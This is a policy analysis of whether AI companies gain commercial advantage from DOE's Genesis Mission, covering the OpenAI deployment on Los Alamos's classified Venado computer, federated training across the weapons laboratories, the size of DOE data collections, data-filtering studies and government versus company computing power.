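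Training requires a separate calculation, in which the computer compares the model's output with a target, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and overwrites the weights with slightly better ones. Inference computes an answer *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*) from the weights *W* and the prompt *x*. Training replaces *W* with *W* − *η*∇*L*, where *L* measures the error, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* is a small step size. Training does not happen by accident while a model is in use, because somebody has to set it up, choose the data and save a new file.

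A tool called Terrier, also on the classified network at Los Alamos, shows how useful a model can be without any such training. It searches more than two million documents, some dating back to the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes it as a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and the model then answers from them. If the laboratory disconnected the documents, the model would be no better at weapons physics than before. Language models also helped build the index by summarising documents and picking out keywords. Terrier's managers had calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the whole collection.

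Retrieval also makes it easier for a weapons laboratory to control access to information. Terrier's developers must ensure that users see only files for which they have the right clearance and a need to know. They can enforce that rule on a collection of documents, but would struggle to enforce it on a model trained on all of them, because anyone allowed to question the model might extract information from a file they could not open.

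Vox also wrote that information from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is "now training data for artificial intelligence", but did not identify the AI. Los Alamos could well be training its own models on test records, and it could in principle fine-tune a copy of o3. Neither would change the o3 on OpenAI's own servers.

### The routes back to the company

The classified computers at Los Alamos are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. An ordinary chatbot sends each conversation to the company's servers, where staff can study it if the contract allows. A chatbot on Venado cannot do this. Somebody trained in classification has to review any information before a person carries it out. Los Alamos gives documents that pass this review a number beginning with LA-UR, for "unlimited release", and its press release about o3 has one.

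Classified prompts and answers cannot leave the computer. A question can be classified even when its answer is not, because it may reveal what weapons designers are worried about. A scientist could write an unclassified version of a question and ask for its release, but this would be slow and would produce only a handful of examples, while a company would want many thousands.

**Weights fine-tuned on secret data** also cannot leave the classified computer, because under Gil's rule a model counts as data. Reviewers cannot black out the secret parts of the weights and release the rest, as they can with a report, because nobody can reliably say which of the billions of numbers hold a given fact.

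The Pentagon's plans show that the same problem would arise if a company took part in the training. In 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models in classified settings had been allowed to read such data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would first see how well the models did with unclassified data. It would still own the data, and company staff would need a clearance to see it. The training would use copies of the models in a secure data centre, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The improved copies would presumably have to stay there, but the engineers might still leave with a better idea of how to train a model on technical archives, which would have some value.

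**Bug reports** can get out in part. If the software crashes or runs slowly, a laboratory employee can describe the fault without mentioning weapons. But if o3 gives a wrong answer about plutonium, the example that OpenAI's engineers would most like to see is probably classified. The laboratory might tell them only that the model handles long technical documents badly. That would help a little, but it would not give them a problem with a known answer, which they need for training.

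**Cleared company staff.** OpenAI's cleared safety researchers could watch the model fail and understand why. But the law forbids them to put Restricted Data on a company computer or describe it to uncleared colleagues, and this obligation continues after they leave the job. They could tell colleagues that the model needs work on some general skill, if the weakness is not itself secret. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many researchers do this or what they may report.

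Los Alamos scientists publish a great deal of unclassified research, and some classified work is eventually published after review. OpenAI can train on these papers, but so can any rival with access to the journals. OpenAI would gain a head start only if its staff had helped with the research or seen an early draft.

**Lessons that people carry out in their heads** are the hardest to police and probably the most valuable. OpenAI's engineers now know how to install a model on a government supercomputer that they cannot reach over the internet. They may also know roughly how much computing thousands of scientists use and which features those scientists ask for. In August 2025 Sherwin Wu, who runs engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, joined other company representatives for a panel discussion at Los Alamos and a tour of its facilities. Visitors can get ideas from such a visit without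 seeing a classified document. Grider also told a journalist how quickly people came to depend on the model, which is useful information about demand.

Most of this knowledge would help OpenAI sell to other secretive customers, but some could also help its models. If its staff learned that weapons scientists often need help with a certain kind of materials problem, and could say so without revealing a secret, the company could hire outside physicists to write similar problems from public sources. The benefit would be knowing which problems to write, which a rival could also learn by asking materials scientists at a university, though perhaps less quickly.

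These limits depend little on trust between the laboratory and the company. Even if Los Alamos wanted to help OpenAI build a better commercial model, its staff could not hand over the classified material that makes Venado unusual.

### What flows back from unclassified use

Outside the classified networks, scientists' computers are often physically connected to the company's. The contract and how the laboratory has set up the service then determine what the company may learn.

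When Sandia employees began asking for something like ChatGPT, managers worried that sensitive data would end up in a model's training set. They asked staff to work with Microsoft on a private version, according to the Albuquerque Journal. SandiaAI Chat appeared in May 2024 and was the first chat-based AI system in the nuclear weapons complex. Employees can use it for sensitive but unclassified questions. AFCEA's *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform* reported that Sandia does not share the questions and answers with Microsoft or OpenAI, and that the system cannot learn from earlier questions, so even daily use may not improve OpenAI's next model.

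In April 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to buy AI under contracts that permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on the government's non-public inputs, or on the resulting outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. National laboratories often buy through the contractors that run them, so it is less clear how far the memorandum applies to their purchases.

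OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers that, by default, they will not train their models on what those customers type or the answers they receive. Customers can opt in, for example by choosing to send feedback. Anthropic's contract with Livermore may differ from its standard terms. If it does not, Anthropic would have no right to train on the conversations laboratory staff have with Claude in their ordinary work, though it might still learn from examples they chose to report.

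Feedback was one of the main purposes of the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session, where scientists tried OpenAI's models on their own problems. No air gap kept this feedback from reaching OpenAI, and the participants knew the company wanted to learn from them. OpenAI has described its broader work with the laboratories as a way to find out where its models help scientists and where they "fall short".

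OpenAI could use the scientists' problems and corrections to test and train its models. A problem with a correct answer can become a test question for checking whether the next version does better, or a training task in which the model is rewarded for reaching the right answer. OpenAI has not said how many answers the scientists judge, but if each of the 1,000 scientists judged ten, the company would have 10,000 expert judgements. That is far less than the text used for pretraining, but it would be a sizeable collection for testing or fine-tuning a model in specialised fields.

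How much OpenAI gained from the Jam Session is unknown. The company's account is promotional and describes no resulting improvement. Scientists trying a new tool for a day may also ask easier questions than they would after a month. Still, the Jam Session is better evidence of a possible advantage than the Venado deployment. Because nothing about the session was secret, it attracted less attention, and its results could go straight to OpenAI's developers.

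### A model that the laboratories kept

While OpenAI's model was in use on Venado, the three weapons laboratories were training a prototype of their own, called Chandler. They wanted to use data that they could not easily share even with one another. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project at Sandia, said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that commercial language models often fall short on questions relevant to NNSA's work because developers cannot access the specialised data.

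The method, federated learning, lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each laboratory starts with the same model and trains its copy on its own documents. It then sends the altered weights, but not the documents, to be averaged with the others. If a particular weight has become 0.2 at Sandia, 0.3 at Livermore and 0.4 at Los Alamos, a simple average makes it 0.3. The laboratories receive the averaged model and begin another round. In the standard version of the method, a laboratory with more data has more influence on the average:

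*W* = (*n*₁*W*₁ + *n*₂*W*₂ + *n*₃*W*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

Here *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ are the three sets of weights, and *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the amounts of data behind them.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes how the team began with Meta's Llama 3 models, at sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and later added a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model from Nvidia. Both companies let anyone download the weights, so the laboratories did not need to ask for access or send anything back. One dataset was about 2 billion tokens of scientific preprints posted since January 2024, after the Llama models' training data ended. The team used these public papers to compare federated training with ordinary training on all the data in one place. The other dataset came from the laboratories, and Sandia's first contribution to it was about 150 million tokens.

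In the test with public papers, ordinary training of the 8-billion-weight model took 45 hours and federated training took 28, including some time waiting for the machines to become free. By August 2026 the team had trained the largest model, with 70 billion weights, in the ordinary way but was still working on the federated run. Long runs tended to fail because the computers at all three sites had to stay synchronised, even though the programs coordinating them sat idle most of the time. Carlson reports that reinforcement learning, in which another language model judged the answers, improved performance at a much higher cost, but does not give test scores, so it is too early to say how much the laboratories' data helped.

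Chandler also shows how cautious the laboratories are with weights. All three laboratories belong to NNSA, yet their computing executives signed a memorandum of understanding before the laboratories exchanged weights. The researchers are still studying how to stop the model from memorising and repeating the data. A private company would find it much harder to justify a request for a copy, particularly once classified data are involved. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for the project, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need to train and repeatedly retrain models on its classified datasets. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* gives the purpose as shortening the cycle for modernising nuclear weapons, which now takes more than a decade.

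In this arrangement the government keeps both the data and the improved model, but the companies also benefited. Early versions of the federated-learning software, including Nvidia's NVFlare, could barely handle models of this size. The team worked directly with the developers, and NVFlare now needs much less memory and sends less data across the network. The laboratory's bug reports therefore improved a company's product, although that product was software for training models and the work was probably unclassified. NVFlare is open source, so Nvidia's competitors can use the improvements too.

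## Whether government scientific data would improve a frontier model

Chandler is the most direct test of whether the weapons laboratories' own documents make a language model better at science, but its developers have not published test scores. For now, the answer has to come from other evidence, starting with what data the government holds and what condition they are in.

### What is public, what is held back and what is secret

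A rival can already download a large part of what DOE's scientists have written. The department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) runs a free search tool that covers more than 75 years of reports, datasets, software and patents. OSTI counts over 3 million records, about half of them citations to journal articles. Many records only point to works held elsewhere. In January 2017, OSTI's *Catalogue of Collections* listed more than 427,000 full-text documents. Queen's University Library's *OSTI.GOV*, an undated guide, lists 445,000.

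Some of the most useful public data come from databases of measurements and calculations. The Protein Data Bank holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the Materials Project, which publishes the calculated properties of well over 100,000 inorganic materials. The Joint Genome Institute, also at Berkeley Lab, publishes the genomes of plants and microbes.

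Unclassified material that DOE has not released is harder to count. It includes technical reports that are restricted, for instance, because they contain export-controlled information or results that a CRADA protects. OSTI makes these available to DOE staff but not to the public. The unreleased material also includes old reports on paper and microfiche that nobody has scanned. Anyone can request a copy of these old reports, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Reports* warns that DOE may have to review the document first.

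By volume, most of the unreleased material is probably raw instrument readings and simulation output that scientists never wrote up. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory used 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes) of data from a single collider to develop one AI model, according to *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026). Other agencies are bringing their collections to the Genesis Mission, and NASA alone plans to explore more than 150 petabytes with AI.

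The classified data include the weapons designs, test records and production histories that the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) laboratories and plants hold. Secrecy keeps this material out of commercial models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, covers NNSA's experimental, simulation and manufacturing data as well as civilian science, but gives no quantities.

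### What the data teams had delivered by late 2026

The executive order in the Federal Register gave the Secretary until 24 March 2026 to choose a first set of data for the Mission and to plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies. DOE does not appear to have published its choice. In February, Gil said the department would show its data curation work during the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

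The Department of Energy prepares and shares its scientific data for AI mainly through two linked programmes. The American Science Cloud stores and distributes data and models, and ModCon, a consortium of all 17 national laboratories with companies and universities, builds the tools that prepare them. In *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, the department promised that both industry and the laboratories would be able to "curate and apply" its AI-ready data.

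The most detailed progress report is *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026), a May 2026 talk by ModCon's deputy director. It described an April hackathon with more than 180 participants. A team that studies critical minerals uploaded 95 data files, and the software identified their structure and turned them into 90 searchable tables in under two hours. This was a good test of the software, but 90 tables are a very small part of the laboratories' data. Staff still had to set up storage and permissions by hand. They had written about 350 "cards" (short standard descriptions) for models and agents, but cards for data were still to come.

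Old data often lack adequate descriptions. Numbers from a 1980s experiment are little use for training if nobody recorded the units, the instrument's faults or which runs the scientists threw away. ModCon therefore wants specialists to write down what only they know about the best collections in a longer "datasheet". A computer can draft one, but someone who remembers the experiment has to finish it, and some of those people have retired.

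Grisham (2026), who helps lead the Mission's data team, explained the same month that data will stay with the laboratories and programmes that own them. Each owner keeps control of access, and approved users can find and request data through a shared gateway. Grisham listed several unsolved problems, including data use agreements with companies, security standards and the modernisation of "large troves" of old data. Another was the mosaic effect, in which individually harmless facts reveal something sensitive when combined. This is a particular problem for AI because training on a whole archive combines all the facts in it. A reviewer might reasonably approve each of a thousand reports on metals under pressure and still object to a model trained on all of them.

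By summer, Fermilab (2026), a particle physics laboratory, was providing petabytes of storage. In July the Department of Energy demonstrated the Platform in a video, and some of the audience were disappointed that it was pre-recorded. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the Platform would include laboratory datasets. In late November the department's *Transformational AI and Data* offered a template for data cards and said that every Genesis dataset should have one, whatever its size or sensitivity, but it did not report how many do.

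A year into the Mission, DOE had built many systems for preparing data but had published little about how much data they had processed. Gil's remark in November that a "huge amount of effort" was still required is consistent with this. The pace could change quickly, since ModCon's tools let scientists direct an AI agent such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex to do much of the cleaning.

The Platform may also create data that no archive contains. Grisham said it could store every "thought" and response that AI agents produce, along with the guidance and corrections people give them. AI developers would probably value a large record of agents attempting real research, with experts' corrections, more than most old reports. DOE has not said whether companies will be able to train on these records.

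### The closest case to training on unreleased data

Neither DOE nor the companies appear to have announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI has trained a commercial model on unreleased laboratory data. The closest known case involves Arcee AI, a much smaller company that develops open-weight models.

Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* describes a model that Arcee will train on material from the laboratories, which may include measurements from user facilities, simulation output, research software and logs of supercomputer runs. Arcee will curate the data and do both the pretraining and the later training, while laboratory scientists will set the tasks and judge the results. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* quotes Gil as calling it "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories".

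The Department of Energy (DOE) lets material into the project only after a release review, and the model will not have blanket access to the department's systems. DOE opened the wider programme, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, to outside contributors on 7 August (Department of Energy, 2026). Applicants first send only a description of their data. Reviewers then check scientific fit, rights, readiness and technical integration before making a final selection, and each contributor sets terms for how others may handle its material. According to DOE, contributors who passed the review had until 28 August to deliver their first data for pretraining. DOE listed Arcee as its only partner at the time. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* reported that month that the model was still under development.

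Genesis-Science-1 partly supports the case that laboratory partnerships give AI companies a lead, because Arcee, a private company, will handle laboratory material that its rivals have not seen. Arcee will also learn which material helps and how to turn it into training tasks. But anyone will be able to download the finished model, including OpenAI and companies with no agreement. Any lead would have to come from Arcee's experience and from data that contributors do not allow it to publish.

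The plan also suggests what the unreleased data might add. Arcee wants to build "workbenches" that contain old code, conflicting logs, partial results and failures, so that the model can practise deciding what to try next. Scientific papers leave out most of this material, such as simulations that crashed, so a company that wants to train a model to do research, and not only answer questions about it, cannot get much of it from journals.

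In May, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported a different arrangement, in which Reflection AI, another open-model company, will supply models that DOE can customise for its own data. DOE may never need to show Reflection that data.

### How much text there is

No source gives the average length of a DOE report, so suppose it is 50 pages with 450 words on each. At about 1.33 tokens per word, that is roughly 600 tokens a page and 30,000 a report.

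445,000 documents × 30,000 tokens ≈ 13 billion tokens

The leading American companies no longer disclose how much text they use for pretraining, but Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a figure of 36 trillion tokens. DOE's public full-text collection would equal about 0.04% of that. The table shows the same calculation for other collections, assuming 10,000 tokens per journal article and 30,000 per document of any other kind, except for Chandler, where the laboratories counted the tokens themselves.

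| Text | Tokens | Share of 36 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public full-text documents | 13 billion | 0.04% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million journal articles | 28 billion | 0.08% |
| All 3 million OSTI records, if each were a full report | 90 billion | 0.25% |
| The 2 million documents in Terrier, on Los Alamos's classified network | 60 billion | 0.17% |
| Sandia's first contribution to Chandler | 0.15 billion | 0.0004% |

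The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the conclusion. Even the third row, which is deliberately generous, comes to a quarter of one per cent. DOE's reports would add very little text to a frontier company's corpus, and the companies have probably trained on many of them already because the reports are public.

The 13 billion tokens would take up about 53 gigabytes, while the physical data from the Brookhaven collider are more than five million times larger. *A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets* converts exabytes of such data (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes) into tokens and gets a total on the order of a quintillion. This makes its comparison with GPT-5 look dramatic, even though one collision looks much like millions of others.

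A small amount of text could still matter, because developers can train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that a model can go over the same data about four times and learn nearly as much as it would from new text. Companies also save their best material for the end of pretraining or for fine-tuning, where 13 billion tokens would be a very large collection.

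Government scientific data is most useful to a model when it is rare. If a laboratory measured how an unusual alloy ages and never published the result, 36 trillion tokens of text from other sources will not contain it. A model might estimate the result from theory, but it could not learn it from more web pages. Such data can also be expensive to replace. The organisation that runs the American part of the Protein Data Bank estimates that determining one structure costs about $100,000 on average, although the resulting file is tiny. A report on a reactor experiment may condense several years' work into 50 pages, and a rival without a reactor cannot repeat the experiment.

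This argument applies only to unreleased results that a model's users care about. Ten thousand unreleased reports on routine equipment tests, for example, would give a partner rare data of almost no value.

### The comparison with AlphaFold

Officials often use AlphaFold to explain what the Genesis Mission could do. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Meet Dario Gil*, Gil said scientists took 50 years to catalogue 200,000 protein structures, and AlphaFold then predicted 200 million in two years. Success for Genesis would mean 50 to 100 comparable breakthroughs across the sciences within three to five years.

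Public data can be extremely valuable to an AI company, as the Protein Data Bank shows. Brookhaven National Laboratory set it up in 1971, and governments paid for most of the research behind it. Journals later required scientists to deposit their structures in a standard format before publication. Google DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 of these structures, together with public databases of protein sequences, and would have had almost nothing to train it on without the Protein Data Bank.

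In Gil's comparison, though, the 200,000 structures are mostly experimental results, while the 200 million are predictions, many good and some poor. AlphaFold also had an unusually suitable problem, because the task was to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, and experiments can check the prediction. Since 1994, a public contest had tested prediction programs on structures the entrants had not seen.

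Few of DOE's collections are so tidy. Gil said in February that some scientific problems lack suitable data and that others need better AI methods, according to Zhang. He looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", where a model's results improve steadily as it gets larger and trains on more data. The Brookhaven physicists said their collider model improves this way. IFP also expects AI to help some sciences less than others because they lack data or instruments. If the Protein Data Bank is the standard, 50 to 100 breakthroughs in five years would require dozens of collections that are already nearly as good, or automated laboratories that can build them much faster than people did. DOE is funding some new collections, such as the RNA database in its October awards, which it hopes will help engineers design resilient crops.

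AlphaFold is evidence against the claim that government data gives a company a lead, though officials cite it in support. Dozens of academic groups entered the 2020 contest with access to the same structures as DeepMind, which won by a wide margin because of its methods, staff and computing power. Its lead then shrank quickly. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (2021), by Baek, DiMaio, Anishchenko and colleagues, most of them in David Baker's group at the University of Washington, reported a method that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy within a year of the contest.

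The same thing happened with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. DeepMind published it in May 2024 without the code. By November, Wohlwend, Corso, Passaro and colleagues had released *Boltz-1* (2024), an open model of similar accuracy trained on public data.

Materials science followed a similar course. Merchant, Batzner, Schoenholz and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the Materials Project and similar public databases and predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). They released the 380,000 most stable publicly. Meta made its own data. Working with Berkeley and other institutions, it used about six billion hours of processor time to simulate molecules, and in 2025 the team published the results of more than 100 million calculations as *Open Molecules 2025*. The collaboration included a national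 laboratory, but the data came mainly from Meta's computers, and Meta's competitors can use the data too.

The cases show that open data produce short leads, and that a company with enough computing power can sometimes generate a substitute for the data. It can do this for calculations on molecules, but not for measurements that need a reactor, a particle accelerator or plutonium. The cases do not show what would happen if a company had an exclusive collection, because none of these companies had one. If a single company had controlled the Protein Data Bank and kept it secret, Baker's group could not have caught up in a year.

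### Experiments that add or remove a field of knowledge

Some of the best evidence on how useful specialised data are comes from safety researchers who wanted to know whether leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's training would make it safer.

O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested how removing a subject from the training data affects a model in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They pretrained several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on all of the text, and others on a version from which automatic filters had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that subject, in some tests close to guessing, but about as well as the others on general knowledge and reasoning. The gap on biological threats remained after a good deal of further training.

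Anthropic found a smaller effect when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker, Panickssery and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance and barely changed its scores in other subjects. Since the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, the test had little room to show a larger loss.

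In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless test case and removed medical text from the training data of models of many sizes. The effect was greater in larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as poor at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This result is the most useful for judging a possible lead because it measures the effect of missing data in terms of computing power. A company with no medical text could not realistically make up for it by buying more chips.

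Biological models, which train on genetic sequences instead of prose, show a similar pattern. Brixi, Durrant, Ku and colleagues trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, but for safety they left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025). The model could predict the effects of many mutations in human and bacterial genes, but despite its extensive general training, it did little better than chance on proteins from human viruses.

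All four experiments suggest that a model needs some data from a field to be good at it. But they compare a model that has seen most of a field's literature with one that has seen almost none. A rival without a DOE agreement can still train on textbooks, journals and hundreds of thousands of public reports, and lacks only what the laboratories have held back. A model probably learns much more from the first papers on a subject than from the last ones, so the seven-thousandfold figure is a poor guide to the value of the withheld documents.

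A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model on all public data, add the unreleased laboratory data to one copy's training, and compare their answers to new questions. The Chandler team could run a similar test, since it has a general model, laboratory documents and a set of public papers for comparison. Genesis-Science-1 might provide another test if Arcee publishes results with and without the laboratory material.

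### Specialised models against general ones

A company could benefit from laboratory data by building a specialised scientific model or by improving its general one. A specialised model gives only a brief advantage if the next general model outperforms it, so it matters how the two kinds compare on the same tasks.

A case from finance shows that a stronger general model can outperform one trained on a very good private archive. Bloomberg had been collecting financial documents for decades, and in 2023 it trained BloombergGPT on 363 billion tokens of them, along with a similar amount of general text. Within weeks, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan, Zhu et al., 2023) compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on most of the shared tests. On one that required calculations from company reports, it scored 76% against BloombergGPT's 43%.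 GPT-4 was almost certainly a much larger model, so the result does not show that Bloomberg's data were worthless.

Astronomers had more success. De Haan, Ting, Ghosal and colleagues took one of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion weights, and trained it further on astronomy papers and on questions and answers written from them. Their *AstroMLab 4* (2025) reports that it beat every other model they tried on 4,425 astronomy questions, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The papers were public, so the general models had probably been trained on many of them too. The extra training still helped, which suggests that a company can improve a model in a narrow field by concentrating on public text. General models have improved much since that comparison.

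In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), Narayanan, Braza, Griffiths and colleagues at the non-profit FutureHouse trained a general model with 24 billion weights on 640,730 chemistry problems whose answers a computer could check. The model did better than frontier models and human experts at designing molecules to a specification. Assuming 500 tokens per problem, which is a guess, the set would be about 320 million tokens, roughly a fortieth of the estimate for DOE's public reports. This is probably the most encouraging of these results for a company that wants to use laboratory data, because it suggests that a few hundred thousand measurements, written as problems, could improve a general model more than a much larger set of documents.

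Some scientific data do not suit a chatbot in any form. A language model cannot predict a protein's structure as well as AlphaFold, and it would be a poor substitute for the Brookhaven physicists' collider model. A general model can call such a program as a tool and explain the result, and DOE has designed its Platform to work this way. In one demonstration Corley described, scientists used Claude to submit materials calculations to a supercomputer at Berkeley. In another, AI agents searched the data catalogue for information to use in their answers.

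If AI models can reach most laboratory data only through tools and searches, the data stay with DOE, and a competitor's model could quickly start using the same tools. Training on the results would require permission that no large AI company is yet known to have.

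## Computing power: who supplies it to whom

If DOE let a partner company train its own models on the laboratories' computers, the company could benefit without receiving any laboratory data. For the largest AI companies, this would matter only if the government's computers were large compared with their own.

### Government machines and company clusters

Most of the government's machines are small compared with the AI companies' clusters. Venado has 2,560 AI chips. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, was training models on 230,000. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would have well over a million chips online by the end of the year. Amazon reported in October 2025 that Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000.

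Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago will have the largest of the new government machines. One, Equinox, will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and another, Solstice, will have 100,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev's summary of a talk by Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Nvidia's Ian Buck.

Chips differ in speed, so the table shows the number of chips multiplied by the approximate peak speed of each. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. The speeds are for eight-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI.

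| Machine | AI chips | Petaflops per chip | Total exaflops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 | 2 | 5 |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 | 5 | 50 |
| El Capitan, Livermore | 44,500 | 2 | 90 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 | 17.5 | 1,750 |
| Colossus, xAI, July 2025 | 230,000 | 2 (older chips) or 5 (newer) | 550 |
| Project Rainier, Anthropic, October 2025 | 500,000 | 1.3 | 650 |

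About 30,000 of the chips in Colossus were of the newer type, so its total is:

(200,000 × 2) + (30,000 × 5) = 550,000 petaflops = 550 exaflops

Colossus has about 110 times Venado's total computing power. A training run that took Colossus a month would take Venado about nine years, even if the weapons scientists gave up the whole machine. The company figures are from 2025, and the companies have kept building, so the gap in late 2026 is probably wider.

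Solstice is the exception, because it would have about three times the computing power that Colossus had in mid-2025. Its advertised speed of 5,000 exaflops works out to 50 petaflops for each of its 100,000 chips. That is Nvidia's figure for four-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than eight-bit and used mainly for inference. El Capitan's official speed of about 1.8 exaflops comes from a test in 64-bit arithmetic, so comparing the two figures would make Solstice look thousands of times faster. If both machines used eight-bit arithmetic, Solstice would be about 20 times faster.

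Solstice does not appear to be running yet. The only new supercomputer in DOE's November 2026 fact sheet was Lux, at Oak Ridge. Dell is building another, which was due by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission*. It will be used for work on fusion, materials and the design of biological molecules. Los Alamos will get the Mission and Vision supercomputers, but the announcements do not appear to include the number of chips in either.

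AI companies are buying Rubin chips too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that ten gigawatts of data centres is equivalent to four to five million Nvidia chips. By that measure, a one-gigawatt site would hold four or five times as many chips as Solstice, and several AI companies have announced sites of that size. Wright does not expect DOE to compete. According to GovCIO Media, he said that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them.

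### What the companies have pledged

Most of the computing power that has changed hands under the Genesis Mission has gone from companies to scientists. The eleven companies made their $2.4 billion pledge at a Washington summit in October 2026, where the administration also launched the programmes in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, gives figures for five of them. In millions of dollars, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised:

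1,000 + 500 + 200 + 150 + 150 = 2,000

The other six companies therefore account for about $400 million. Anthropic's share reportedly covers three years, or $50 million a year.

The October total probably includes most of what companies had promised in July, when DOE announced more than $800 million. Adding the two would give $3.2 billion, but by early December Nvidia put the consortium's total at $2.5 billion. The July commitments also covered more than computing, because DOE counted scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding as well as credits and access to models.

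According to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026), the money will support university research, quantum computing in the United States and cloud providers that serve the government, but Nvidia has not disclosed the split. Some of it may therefore go to companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

Google has given the most detail about what it is providing. In July, *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Researchers with Genesis awards will get specialised tools such as AlphaFold 3 and AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that designs algorithms. Tens of thousands of laboratory employees will also get a government version of Gemini, Google's chatbot, for one year. If they come to depend on it, Google will be well placed to sell DOE a second year.

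A credit is worth less to a scientist if no machine is available. Constantin points out that the companies sell the same computing time to commercial customers, and that nobody has explained how they will reserve any for research. A credit's face value may also be well above the company's cost of providing the service.

Still, the pledges are large compared with anything a model developer could get from Venado. Suppose an AI chip rents for $3 an hour. Renting every AI chip in Venado for a year would then cost:

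2,560 chips × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $67 million

OpenAI's $200 million would cover about three years of that. OpenAI gets no computing time in return on Venado, which serves only the weapons laboratories. It is clearly not saving money on computers, but it may hope to gain customers or influence, or see its contribution as a price of entry.

DOE has reasons to welcome the help. The executive order committed no funding to the Mission, as the American Institute of Physics noted in its science policy newsletter. Only part of the $5 billion in later federal commitments will buy computing power.

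### Chip and cloud suppliers gain differently

The national laboratories are customers of Nvidia and AMD and a showcase for their chips. Nvidia is supplying seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos, and AMD's chips power El Capitan and Frontier, two of the world's fastest supercomputers. Scientists who adapt their programs to one company's chips then have a reason to buy from that company again.

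Nvidia is also unusually well placed to learn what scientists need. Buck said the company is involved in more than 170 of the Mission's first-phase projects and all 14 second-phase challenges, according to EconoTimes. DOE encouraged this by requiring large teams applying for its $293 million funding round to include a private partner, Wilkinson reported. Nvidia can use what it learns to improve its chips and software, but it sells those to nearly every American AI developer. A better Nvidia chip would give OpenAI no lead over Anthropic, because both can buy it.

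Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle gain in a similar way, by hosting scientists' work and winning government contracts. A developer that only makes models, such as Anthropic, can hope only for paying users and useful feedback. Its market at the laboratories may be limited, since Gil expects them to rely mostly on open models.

Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud and develops Gemini, so a single project can help it in several ways. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, researchers connected Gemini to their microscopes and cut calibration time from more than 90 minutes to about 13. Google's engineers could learn from this how to make Gemini better at running instruments, which would more plausibly benefit the model than the computing time involved.

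### Machines and sites that companies can share

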